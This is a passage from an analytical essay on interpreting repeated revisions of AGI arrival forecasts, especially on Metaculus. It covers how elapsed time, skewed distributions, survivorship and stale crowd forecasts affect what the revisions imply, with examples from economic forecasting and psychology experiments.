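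If the standard deviation is 5 years instead of 2, the ratio for ten one-year shortenings falls from 17 to 1.6, and the reader learns almost nothing about the forecaster. The net revision is still 1.5 years per year, so the conclusion about the news does not change.

### Skewed forecasts usually creep and occasionally jump

The test also assumed that rational revisions follow a symmetric bell curve, but Lewis notes that revisions to skewed forecasts don't. Usually, evidence builds up in favour of the most likely outcome, and the average moves slowly towards that value. Occasionally, the evidence moves the average far into the tail. Lewis gives the example of a young start-up, whose most likely market value is zero. A forecast of its average value should usually fall, but rise sharply in the rare case that the company succeeds.

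An AGI date with a long late tail behaves the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a 10-year wait and a 30% chance to a 100-year wait, for a mean of 37 years. If the forecaster learns which wait is correct, the mean moves 27 years earlier with probability 70% and 63 years later with probability 30%. The forecast is unbiased, because 0.7 × 27 and 0.3 × 63 both equal 18.9, but the date moves earlier more than twice as often as later.

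If evidence about the wait arrives gradually, the same forecaster can shorten the forecast many times in a row. Suppose each year brings a sign that is always good if the wait is 10 years, and good with probability 80% if the wait is 100 years. The first bad sign then shows that the wait is 100 years. As long as the signs are good, the mean changes as follows.

| Good signs so far | Chance of the 10-year wait | Mean date, in years from the start | Revision |
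|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 37.0 | |
| 1 | 74% | 33.0 | 4.0 years earlier |
| 2 | 78% | 29.4 | 3.6 earlier |
| 3 | 82% | 26.2 | 3.2 earlier |
| 4 | 85% | 23.4 | 2.8 earlier |
| 5 | 88% | 21.1 | 2.4 earlier |

The chance of nine good signs in a row is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8^9, or 74%. A reader who treated each revision as a coin flip would put the chance of nine straight shortenings at 1 in 512 and wrongly conclude that a rational forecaster was biased. The drift does not affect the 74% figure, because AGI can't arrive in the first nine years under either possibility.

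To avoid this mistake, the reader has to compare the sizes of the possible revisions. In the first year, a 94% chance of moving 4 years earlier balances a 6% chance of moving 63 years later. But the reader can only do this sum by knowing that the forecaster takes a 100-year wait seriously. In the published means alone, all nine revisions are earlier and so is their average, because the large revision that would balance them never happened. (If this forecaster published medians, there would be no run to explain, since the median stays at year 10 until a bad sign appears.)

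Drift therefore pushes the usual revision later, while skew pushes it earlier. Subtracting the drift corrects for the time spent waiting but not for the skew, so a rational forecaster whose distribution has a long tail may still be quite likely to make a run of *net* shortenings.

### How far a rational date should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a rational forecaster who changes their mind must, on average, become correspondingly more certain. When the forecast is a mean date, the expected sum of the squared revisions equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecaster's distribution.

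For example, the wait for the first 0 on the ten-sided die has a variance of 90. Each failed roll moves the mean date one day later, which adds 1 to the total squared movement. Rolling the first 0 moves the date nine days earlier, which adds 81. On average there are nine failures before the first 0, so the expected total is 9 + 81 = 90.

Nine tenths of the expected movement thus comes from the jump at the end, which no AGI series yet contains. Without that jump, applying the rule would show excess movement even for a forecaster who made no mistakes. Each failed roll adds 1 to the movement but leaves the variance at 90, so the forecaster seems to have changed their mind without learning anything. A successful roll adds 81 to the movement and reduces the variance by 90. Failures are nine times as common as successes, so the excess of 1 after each failure and the shortfall of 9 after a success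 cancel on average.

Augenblick and Rabin also prove that for any series of expected values, there is a rational forecaster for whom that series is very likely. For example, a forecaster might have a 99% chance each year of a net revision to a date one year earlier, and a 1% chance of a net revision to a date 99 years later. The average revision is zero, but the chance of ten shortenings in a row is about 90%. A critic who called this forecaster biased would have to show that the forecaster never believed in the 99-year jump. A published 90th percentile only a decade or two away would be good evidence of that.

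Probabilities are easier to judge than dates because they must stay between 0 and 1. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) track the probability that a quantity will end up below a fixed threshold. For AGI, this would be the probability of arrival by a given year. If the probability starts at π, its squared changes until the question resolves should add up to π(1 − π) on average, which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a total of 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is nearer 1.31.

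Adding up the squared changes in a forecast catches forecasters who swing back and forth, but a steady run in one direction adds little to the total. If the chance of AGI by some year rises from 20% to 80% in ten equal steps, the squared changes add up to only 10 × 0.06², or 0.036. A total this small isn't evidence of a mistake either, because a rational forecast can also rise steadily. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day, and who has an even chance of avoiding one. In half of all cases, a rational forecast of his winning climbs from 50% to 100% in tiny daily steps, with almost no squared movement. They recommend using their main statistical test only on data with a total squared movement of at least 3, which would take more than eighty series like the AGI one.

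### Comparing each revision with the one before

Slow updating also shows up in a forecaster's revisions, because a single piece of news moves the date several times. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who dislikes large changes and always goes halfway from the previous forecast to the best one available. If this forecaster learned something that should bring the AGI date eight years earlier, and nothing else happened, the first four revisions would bring it earlier by 4 years, 2 years, 1 year and 6 months. Each revision is half the previous one plus half of any fresh news, so over a long series, consecutive revisions have a correlation of one half.

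The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for this correlation in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). He calls a series of forecasts of the same event weakly efficient if each forecast makes full use of the earlier ones, so that past revisions don't help predict the next. Testers compare each revision with the one before it to see whether large revisions tend to follow large ones. In forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.

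If professional forecasters are slow that often, a reader might reasonably suspect the same of AGI forecasters before looking at their dates. A test of this on an AGI series should first subtract the drift, because a forecaster with a drift of half a year who receives no news moves the date half a year later every time. Anyone who expects revisions to average zero will take these identical moves as proof of slowness. Measuring each revision from the series' own average removes a constant drift, but not one that grows over the years, as it does when the hazard peaks and then declines. The theorem behind the test also concerns means, so even a rational forecaster may fail it when the forecasts are medians.

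Lack of data is a bigger obstacle. Ten annual revisions give nine pairs, and the standard error of a correlation from nine pairs is about a third. The halfway forecaster's correlation of one half is therefore only 1.5 standard errors from zero, too close to rule out chance. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require about thirty pairs, or three decades of annual revisions. Monthly revisions over the same ten years would give 119 pairs, enough to detect a forecaster who lags by a few months, but they would add little information about one who lags by years.

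Economists have far more data. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast. Clements (1997) showed in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* that when there are only a few forecasts of each event, pooling several events makes the test more powerful. AGI is a single event, so there are no other events to pool. Pooling ten AGI forecasters gives much less than ten times the information, because they all respond to the same model releases and read each other's forecasts.

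### Comparing whole distributions

Nordhaus's test uses one number from each forecast and ignores the rest of the distribution. Wilkinson and Ferro's test uses all of it, and they present it as the first way to check the calibration of a series of full probability forecasts for one event. The procedure is surprisingly simple:

1. Draw a date at random from the new distribution.
2. Find its percentile in the previous distribution.
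3. Repeat for each revision, and for the last forecast use the date on which the event actually happened.

If the forecaster updates coherently, conservation of expected evidence implies that, given what is known today, a date drawn at random from next year's distribution has the same probabilities as a date drawn from today's. Its percentile in today's distribution is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the percentiles found this way in different years don't help predict one another.

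For AGI forecasts, the tester should remove the elapsed year from the old distribution before looking up the percentile. Otherwise, if the forecaster gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving that year, no draw can fall below the 5th percentile, and the average percentile will be 52.5 instead of 50. A forecaster who was biased towards earlier dates by a similar amount would then appear unbiased. Removing the year is like subtracting the drift from the mean, but it corrects the whole distribution.

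The test can catch errors that don't affect the means. Wilkinson and Ferro's example is a forecaster who predicts the sum of several random steps and believes the steps are twice as variable as they are. The forecaster's means are correct, and their revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, so the forecaster passes Nordhaus's test. But the forecast distributions are too wide, so draws from each one fall too close to the middle of the previous distribution. An AGI forecaster who gives needlessly wide intervals and is never surprised would make the same error.

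Early in a series, however, even a large error is very hard to detect. With ten steps to go, the doubled variability makes the spread of the draws, measured on a bell-curve scale, only about 4% too narrow, compared with 21% with two steps to go. A forecaster of AGI may still be near the beginning, and detecting a 4% difference would take over a thousand draws.

Persistent shortening is hard to detect too. Suppose that every year, after allowing for the elapsed time, the new median falls at the old 40th percentile. Someone who starts with a constant hazard of 5% would then make a net revision of about 3.6 years earlier in the first year alone. Half of the random draws would fall below the old 40th percentile instead of 40%, so the expected number in ten years would be five instead of four. That difference is too small to detect, and a second set of random draws from the same forecasts might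 well point the other way. Wilkinson and Ferro think it may be possible to test the revisions directly, without random draws, but they leave this to future research.

The dates could also pass the test and still be wrong. Only the last percentile uses the actual outcome, so, as Wilkinson and Ferro point out, a coherent series of forecasts for one event would probably also pass as a series of forecasts for a completely unrelated event. AGI forecasts don't yet have even that one check against reality, because AGI has not arrived.

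### Series that exist only because AGI has not arrived

Subtracting the drift accounts for AGI not arriving in the year of each revision. But anyone looking back over a series also knows that AGI did not arrive in any of the later years, which changes the early revisions we should expect to see.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path, and learns which in the first year, before AGI could arrive on either. This moves the mean date 10 years earlier if the path is fast and 10 years later if it is slow, so the average revision is zero. Over the next five years, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving on the fast path and no chance on the slow one. Out of 100 histories, 70 still have no AGI at the end of that period, 20 on the fast path and 50 on the slow one. In those 70, the first revision was 4.3 years later on average, even though the forecaster was unbiased,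 because AGI arrived in 30 of the 50 histories where the date had moved earlier, and those are no longer counted.

Financial economists know this problem well because they mostly study markets that are still trading. In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) showed that considering only survivors typically biases measures of long-term dependence towards rejecting a random walk, even when prices do follow one. In their model, which Goetzmann explains in NBER's *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, a price moves randomly and disappears from the record if it falls to a lower bound, so surviving prices have, on the whole, moved away from that bound. Similarly, an AGI forecast leaves the record when AGI arrives, so the surviving dates have, on the whole, moved away from the present.

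This bias makes repeated shortening slightly more surprising, because forecasts in the surviving histories should tend to move later even after the drift is removed. The effect is small if AGI was unlikely to arrive during the period. If AGI had only a 20% chance of arriving within the five years on the fast path, the first revision in the surviving histories would move the date 1.1 years later on average, instead of 4.3.

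Checking many resolved questions, as Lewis recommends, avoids this bias if the questions include events that happened. Augenblick and Rabin had such data from a forecasting tournament in which more than three thousand people predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. Those forecasters moved their probabilities about 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty they resolved. This suggests that they overreacted to new evidence or forgot earlier evidence, whereas the economic forecasters Nordhaus studied changed their minds too slowly. So when an AGI date moves earlier year after year, a reader can't assume from how forecasters generally behave that this one is updating too slowly.

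## Whether forecasters allow for the passage of time

The net revision counts an unchanged date as a move towards earlier AGI, because waiting alone should have pushed the date later. But if someone gives the same date for five years, evidence for earlier AGI may have offset that shift, or they may have repeated an old answer without considering the time that had passed. The published dates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs some idea of how forecasters usually respond to waiting.

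### Empty drawers and late buses

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. The students were asked how likely the letter was to be in the desk after they had found one, four and seven drawers empty. In a matching problem, a tourist waits from 11:30 p.m. until midnight for a bus that has a 60% chance of still running. For an AGI forecaster, the desk corresponds to the period before a deadline, and each empty drawer corresponds to a year without AGI.

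The easiest way to solve this is to picture ten equally likely places for the letter, eight in the desk and two elsewhere. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has therefore fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

Sixty-one university and high-school students each answered one problem about the overall chance and one about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Thirty-five realised that the overall chance falls, but only 12 got the direction of change right for both chances, and nobody gave a full set of correct numbers. In 81 of the 122 answers, the student kept a starting probability fixed, either the overall chance (43 answers) or the chance per drawer or per five minutes (38 answers).

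| Empty drawers | Correct chance that the letter is in the desk | Overall chance kept at 80% | Chance per drawer kept at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | 33% | 80% | 10% |

One of these mistakes moves a forecast date too little, and the other moves it too far. Someone who keeps the probability of AGI by each date fixed, such as "AGI by 2040", also keeps the median fixed, so their drift is zero. Someone who keeps the probability they gave each remaining year fixed drops the years that have passed but doesn't scale up the rest, and at first moves the median twice as far as they should. For example, if AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, one year without it should move the median from year 10 to year 10.5, but this forecaster moves it to year 11. A crowd split evenly between the two mistakes would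 move its average date by about the right amount, even though everyone in it had reasoned incorrectly.

Many students seemed to think of the 80% as a property of the desk. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" All of them had studied some statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that this made the mistake more likely. Students learn that coin tosses are independent, so heads is not "due" after a run of tails. Some then wrongly applied this lesson to a search, where each failure gives the searcher information.

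Students did better on a more concrete version of the problem, in which the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter was certain to be in one of the ten. Among 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% gave correct answers for the overall chance and 67% for the next drawer. None of them then solved the bus problem, including 68 who had just solved the equivalent desk problem. AGI forecasting is more like the bus problem, because the possibility that becomes more likely as one waits, that AGI will arrive after the deadline or never, isn't visible like a locked drawer.

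The psychologists Teigen and Keren later found the same error in a simpler bus problem. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. The bus has either left early or is running more than ten minutes late, and these are equally likely, so he has a 50% chance of catching it. Most people answered 10% or 90%.

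### Predicting a total from the time so far

People did much better when they could draw on experience of how long things last. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long someone who had already been on hold for three minutes would wait in total. Each student made predictions on five topics, each with one of five elapsed times or amounts chosen at random. The median answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions based on real data for life spans, film running times, film earnings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives.

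The best prediction changes with elapsed time in different ways, which correspond to different drifts.

| Example | Best prediction of the total | Increase per extra unit elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Life spans | about 75 years, until the person's age gets close to that | near 0 at first, always below 1 |
| Terms in the House | years served so far, plus a fixed number | 1 |
| Film earnings | earnings so far, times about 1.5 | 1.5 |

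The students' answers followed the right pattern in each case, though nobody had told them what the patterns were. Their answers about time on hold best fitted a rule that multiplies the wait so far by about 1.33, so each minute on hold adds 1 minute 20 seconds to the expected total. This rule assumes that the caller is asked at a random moment in the wait. If the same caller had followed the wait from its start, as AGI forecasters follow the wait for AGI, the correct multiple would be 1.62.

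The question about pharaohs is the closest to forecasting AGI, because the students knew little about the subject. They had to predict the total length of a pharaoh's reign from how long he had already ruled. A separate group's median guess for a typical reign was 30 years, which is far too long. Someone who believed this should add about 12 years to the reign so far, while the historical data imply adding 6.5. The students' answers fitted the larger figure, so their predictions were about six years too long. But the predictions still rose by the right amount, one year for each extra year the pharaoh had ruled.

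The experiment has two limitations as evidence about forecasters. Each student saw only one elapsed time per topic, so nobody had to revise an earlier prediction or was tempted to repeat it. The accuracy also belongs to the group. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply with the same main title, pointed out that the results were averages over many people, and suggested that the averaging was the main reason for their accuracy. (The researchers had to drop a question about the length of marriages because 52% of students answered "forever", which leaves no median, as in an AGI forecast with a large chance of never.)

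McGuire and Kable (2012), in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience*, found that people adjust how long they will wait to the delays they have experienced. They argue that giving up partway can be rational when someone doesn't know how long a delay will last. In several everyday situations, people also predict a longer remaining wait the longer they have already waited, which is correct if the distribution of waiting times has a heavy tail. But nobody has waited for AGI before, so forecasters can't learn its distribution from experience.

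### Forecasting the Federal Reserve's first rate rise

Professional economists faced a similar task after the financial crisis of 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its main interest rate almost to zero that December and left it there until December 2015 (Swanson 2018, *The Federal Reserve Is Not Very Constrained by the Lower Bound*). For those seven years, economists had to keep predicting when the rate would first rise.

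Swanson and Williams (2014) tracked these predictions in the monthly Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. From December 2008 to August 2011, the median expected wait stayed between two and five quarters. Over those 32 months, the forecast date therefore became 1.9 to 3.4 years later, or 0.7 to 1.3 years later for each year that passed.

A constant hazard implies a constant remaining time, but a forecaster who always says "about a year from now" out of habit would produce the same series. The survey also does not show how much of the movement was a response to disappointing economic news. If forecasters expected a recovery to make a rise more and more likely, the hazard was increasing and their forecast dates should have moved later by less than one year per year.

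Some limited evidence on this question comes from interest-rate option prices, which imply a probability that the rate would be below 0.5% five quarters later. If the hazard were constant and there were no news, this probability would not change, because the window moves forward with the calendar. It was between 20% and 45% from September 2008 to mid-2010, then ranged between about 30% and 70% over the following year. Traders had apparently become less confident of an early rise, so the movement in dates probably included some news as well as drift.

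On 9 August 2011, the Fed announced that it expected to keep the rate near zero at least until mid-2013. The median expected wait for a rate increase in the Blue Chip survey jumped to seven quarters or more, the longest answer the published survey could show. In a separate survey of bond dealers, the median wait rose from five quarters in August to nine in September. The expected date therefore moved 13 months later in one month, whereas a constant hazard would have moved it only one month later.

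The Fed's earlier statements had been vaguer. In December 2008 it expected very low rates "for some time", and in March 2009 for "an extended period" (quoted in Campbell 2012). Forecasts changed much more when the Fed named a date, mid-2013. In January 2012, it replaced that date with late 2014.

The forecasts were still much too early. In September 2011, dealers expected to wait nine quarters for the first rise, but it was 17 quarters away. A forecaster who assumed in December 2008 a constant hazard and a median wait of one year would have given a 16% chance of no rise before August 2011, and less than a 1% chance of no rise for seven years. Moving the date later each month accounted for the time that had passed, but did not correct the assumed hazard.

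This is encouraging evidence about professional forecasters, but they had advantages that most AGI forecasters lack. They answered the same survey every month, and until August 2011 they expected the Fed to raise rates within about a year. A forecast of "early 2010" is clearly wrong by the middle of 2010, but someone who said "2045" in 2020 can repeat it for two decades before the date passes. The Fed also controlled when rates rose and could announce its plans, while no single organisation decides when AGI will arrive.

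### A thousand questions on Metaculus

The best direct evidence about Metaculus concerns much shorter periods. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to see whether a change in the community forecast on one day tended to continue on the next. The change was usually followed by a move in the opposite direction, so a forecast that had risen by one percentage point one day was more likely to fall the next.

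The author thought the reversals came from noise, with a few extreme forecasts moving the community number and other forecasts bringing it back. Reversals were more common on questions with few predictions, which fits this explanation. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum. The correlation between one day's change and the next was perhaps 0.1, which the author estimated by eye. At that correlation, a one-point rise would predict a further rise of about a tenth of a point. The momentum disappeared over two days. The author admitted having to "torture the data" to find any momentum and was not completely convinced that it existed.

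These results are good evidence against the idea that Metaculus forecasts usually take several days to reflect news. They also suggest that readers should give little weight to a one-day change in a Metaculus date, particularly on a question with few forecasters.

But the study can't show whether forecasters allow for the passage of time over several years. Suppose the date on a question should move one day later each day, and everyone ignores this. After ten years, the date would be ten years too early. Yet if the date typically changes by about ten days in either direction from one day to the next, the missing day is far too small to notice. Including it would raise the correlation between successive daily changes by only about 0.01, or not at all if the calculation first subtracts the average change.

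Noise can also hide gradual movement. If a forecast stays steady apart from independent errors each day, successive daily changes have a correlation of −0.5, because an unusually high error is usually followed by a lower one. This correlation would barely change if the forecast date also moved one day later each day. Testing whether AGI forecasters neglect the passage of time therefore requires comparing forecasts made several months or years apart.

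### How ignoring time looks like news

Many crowds probably contain both people who allow for the passage of time and people who never revise their dates. Suppose half of a crowd never revises its dates and the other half correctly moves them one year later for each year without AGI. The average date then moves half a year later per year. A reader who subtracts a full year for the passage of time will be left with a revision of half a year earlier, and may conclude that AI is progressing faster than expected.

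Ignoring time can keep a date still, but it can't make the date move earlier. If r is the number of years by which the date moved earlier, b is the proper drift over the same period and w is the share of forecasters who ignore time, then the average effect of news was

r + (1 − w) × b.

The next table uses a drift of one year and gives the news needed to explain a year's revision.

| Observed revision | If everyone allows for time | If half do | If nobody does |
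|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year earlier | 2 years earlier | 1.5 years earlier | 1 year earlier |
| None | 1 year earlier | 0.5 years earlier | none |
| 0.5 years later | 0.5 years earlier | none | 0.5 years later |
| 1 year later | none | 0.5 years later | 1 year later |

If a forecast date moves a year earlier, forecasters received favourable news whichever column is correct, and the columns differ only in how much. If the date stays the same or moves slightly later, whether the news was favourable depends on whether forecasters allowed for the passage of time. A net revision is therefore weakest as evidence of news when it consists mostly of the correction for time passing.

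Nobody has measured w for AGI forecasters. In a study by Falk and colleagues, students kept the overall chance fixed in about a third of their answers, but the puzzle was unfamiliar and they had no money or reputation at stake. Nearly as many answers contained the opposite mistake. A forecaster who makes that mistake gives dates that initially drift by 2b instead of b, so the dates understate favourable news even after the usual correction.

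The formula describes an average date, but a crowd's median can behave differently when the groups are unequal in size. If 60% of forecasters never move their dates and the other 40% keep moving theirs later, the median slows and eventually stops among the dates of the 60%. If only 40% never move their dates, the median eventually moves as fast as the dates of the other 60%. The median of a crowd with a modest number of inattentive forecasters can therefore move at the right rate in the long run, though it will be somewhat too early.

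### Old forecasts in a crowd

Some forecasters may understand drift but not return to update their forecasts. Metaculus publishes a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. This reduces the problem, but how much depends on how often users update.

One version of the weighting ranked forecasters by the age of their latest forecast and gave the n-th oldest a weight proportional to e^√n. The newest 26 of 400 forecasters then hold about half the total weight, as do the newest 54 of 1,600. Those 54 forecasts might all be less than a week old, or some might be as much as two years old, depending on how often people update. The weights are the same either way, because a forecast keeps its place in the ranking until someone else makes a newer one.

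However, the crowd's date can drift at the correct rate even when it includes old forecasts. Suppose everyone's forecast is correct when they make it, nobody learns anything new, and the forecasts in the crowd are always six months old on average. With a drift of one year per year, the crowd's date is always half a year too early, but it still moves a year later each year. Its net revision is zero, as it should be when nobody learns anything new.

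The distortion comes from changes in the average age of the forecasts. If people lose interest in the question and the average age rises from 3 months to 15 over two years, the date moves one year later instead of two, which looks like favourable news. If a major model release then prompts everyone to update, their new forecasts will include 15 months of overdue drift as well as their reaction to the release. The drift might make a large favourable reaction appear much smaller and a small one look like disappointment.

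Recency weighting does not correct for forecasters who enter the same AGI date every month. It gives them more weight than forecasters who made a careful forecast last year.

### Probability on dates that have already passed

A crowd's full probability distribution can reveal old forecasts that its median can't. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next four years, and never updated the forecast, still has 20% on those years after they have passed without AGI. If the crowd's combined forecast has 10% on those years and fresh forecasts have none, old forecasts like this one make up about half the combined forecast's weight.

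Suppose the original forecast was uniform over 20 years, with a median of year 10. After four years without AGI, the median should be year 12. If the crowd forecast is an average of its members' distributions and half the weight belongs to unrevised forecasts, the published median is only year 11.1. A reader who didn't know about the old forecasts would calculate that, after allowing for the passage of time, the crowd had moved its date 0.9 years earlier.

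The earlier shortcut corrects this. The new median is the (1 + q)/2 percentile of the published distribution, where q is now the probability assigned to past dates. Here q is 10%, so the new median is the published 55th percentile, which is year 12. The correction is exact in this example because the old and new forecasts differ only in the elapsed time. In practice, old forecasts also lack several years of news, which rescaling can't add. The correction is also only approximate if the site takes a median of its users' distributions instead of averaging them.

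A forecaster may assign no probability to past dates and still fail to allow for the passage of time. In the uniform example, a forecaster who wants to keep the median at year 10 after four years have passed can do so by spreading the 20% from those years over years 4 to 10. This gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in those six years. If the forecaster had learned only that AGI had not arrived, the right figure would be 37.5%.

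These checks require more than the published medians. With individual forecasts, a reader can compare the median of those made in the past month with the published one. Following the same people over time is better still, since those who update after a big release may have different views from those who don't. The most direct test is to ask forecasters now what date they would give in a year if AGI had not arrived and they had learned nothing else. If they give the same date they give now, but their own probabilities imply that it should move several months later, they are ignoring the passage of time.

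## The Metaculus AGI forecasts with the expected drift removed

In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecasts were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. Both dates were decades later when the two questions opened in 2020. Most of that change happened within about a year, and it was so large that the expected drift hardly matters. The drift matters much more for the small movements since 2023, and in some cases it determines whether they are evidence for or against early AGI.

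### What the system has to do

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) wrote the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August 2020. Each requires a single system that can do four things.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
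| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on sentence puzzles that require common sense | Average 90% on exam-style questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

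The titles and criteria have changed since 2020. Metaculus first titled the easier question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly", so an early article about Metaculus's "AGI date" may refer to what is now the weak date. According to an excerpt on Longterm Wiki, the general question once also required at least 75% on every subject in the knowledge test. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that only the 90% average remained by February 2026. Dropping the 75% minimum made the general question easier, but probably not by much, because a system that could build the car and average 90% would rarely do badly in a single subject.

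Both questions are about a public announcement, so a system built in secret would not settle them. Under the original wording of the weak question, a developer's credible statement can replace a demonstration. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described a system that "subsequently" turns out to qualify, so judges could decide in 2028 that the right answer was 2026.

### The published dates

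For each question, Metaculus shows the median, the quartiles and the probability of a date after the scale ends, around 2200. In August 2025 that probability was 1.4% for general AI and 2.3% for weak AI, so the chance that AGI never arrives has little effect on either median. In the table, the readings for 2020, 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, those for February and March 2026 come from Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from Metaculus. Quartiles are in brackets where Metaculus gave them.

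| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| Spring 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 |
| About Feb 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| Jul 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | |
| Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
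| 26 Feb 2026 | | Apr 2033 |
| 15 Mar 2026 | | Sep 2032 |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

The general-AI date moved seven months earlier between 26 February and 15 March 2026. If most of that was noise, a comparison between any two readings could be off by about half a year.

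### The rise in 2021

The 2023 LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plots the general-AI series, in which the forecast date moved later throughout 2021 and then moved sharply earlier. In the post's straight-line fit to the whole series, the date moves 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. In a second fit, which uses only readings from 2022 on, it moves 16 years earlier per year.

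The two lines give a rough slope for 2021. A fitted line passes through the average of its data, so the average forecast is about 2047 for the whole series, from the first line, and about 2043 from 2022 onwards, from the second. The second line also puts the forecast at the start of 2022 at about 2053. If the readings were evenly spaced from August 2020 to March 2023, those before 2022 must have averaged about 2050. To average 2050 and end at 2053, the date must have moved later by roughly four years per year. The rise may have been steeper, since The Decoder gives a figure of mid-2057 for spring 2022.

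Waiting alone can't explain this. With a constant hazard, the median should have moved one year later over the year, and the crowd probably expected the hazard to rise, which would make the move smaller. For example, a forecaster with a median 30 years away who gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the first ten years had a hazard of about 0.5% a year for that decade and about 3.2% a year after it. That forecaster's median should have moved only about two months later over the year. For the median to drift by four years per year, AGI would have to be four times as likely to arrive in 2021 as in a typical year around 2050, given that it had not yet arrived, and hardly anyone believed that.

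The net revision for 2021 was therefore about three years later, or nearly four if the hazard was rising. That is surprising because the year's research did not look disappointing. One commenter under the post saw 2021 as full of evidence for scaling, the idea that AI systems keep improving as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The forecasters may have read that evidence differently, or the group of forecasters may have changed. The weak question had only about 20 forecasters early on, so a few newcomers could have moved the median by years.

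### The fall in 2022 and 2023

By spring 2023 the general-AI date was almost 26 years earlier than it had been a year before, and the weak date was nearly 17 years earlier. A drift of one year per year increases the fitted slopes of 5.5 and 16 by 18% and 6% respectively. With the two-month drift from the example above, the increases are 3% and 1%. Even without a drift calculation, it is clear that forecasters received a great deal of news in favour of early AGI.

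It is less clear that this was a long run of shortenings. Another commenter suggested that the community made one very steep update in early 2022, after which the date was flat or fell slowly with a lot of noise. A straight line can't distinguish the two. For a series that is flat except for one step, the fitted slope is

6 × u × (1 − u) × (size of the step) / (length of the series),

where u is the fraction of the period that had passed when the step came. A single drop of about 18 years in late April 2022 would produce the slope of 16 by itself. The news would be the same either way, but a single large revision gives no reason to think the crowd was updating slowly, while fifteen months of steady decline might.

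The post also extended both lines to the point where the forecast date would equal the current date. The line for the whole series gave 9 October 2025 for AGI, and the line for the readings from 2022 on gave 31 October 2023. No system met the criteria by either date. If the forecasts were rational, their past slope did not help predict the next revision.

### Two years of small changes

From spring 2023 to August 2025, the general-AI date moved nine months later and the weak-AGI date moved fifteen months later. With a constant hazard, both dates would have moved later by the almost two and a half years that passed, so the net revisions were 1.6 and 1.1 years earlier, even though the forecasts seemed to have stalled to a reader who remembered the earlier drop in the dates.

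With a drift of exactly one year per year, the net revision is simply the change in the remaining time. Reports on AGI forecasts often give the remaining time without saying so. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that estimates such as Metaculus's shifted from 50 years to five. If the first figure dates from 2020 and the second from 2025, the forecast date moved from 2070 to 2030, or 40 years, and the other five years of the shift are calendar time. (The starting point of 2070 is well beyond the 2050 or so that the 2023 fits imply for the general question's first sixteen months.)

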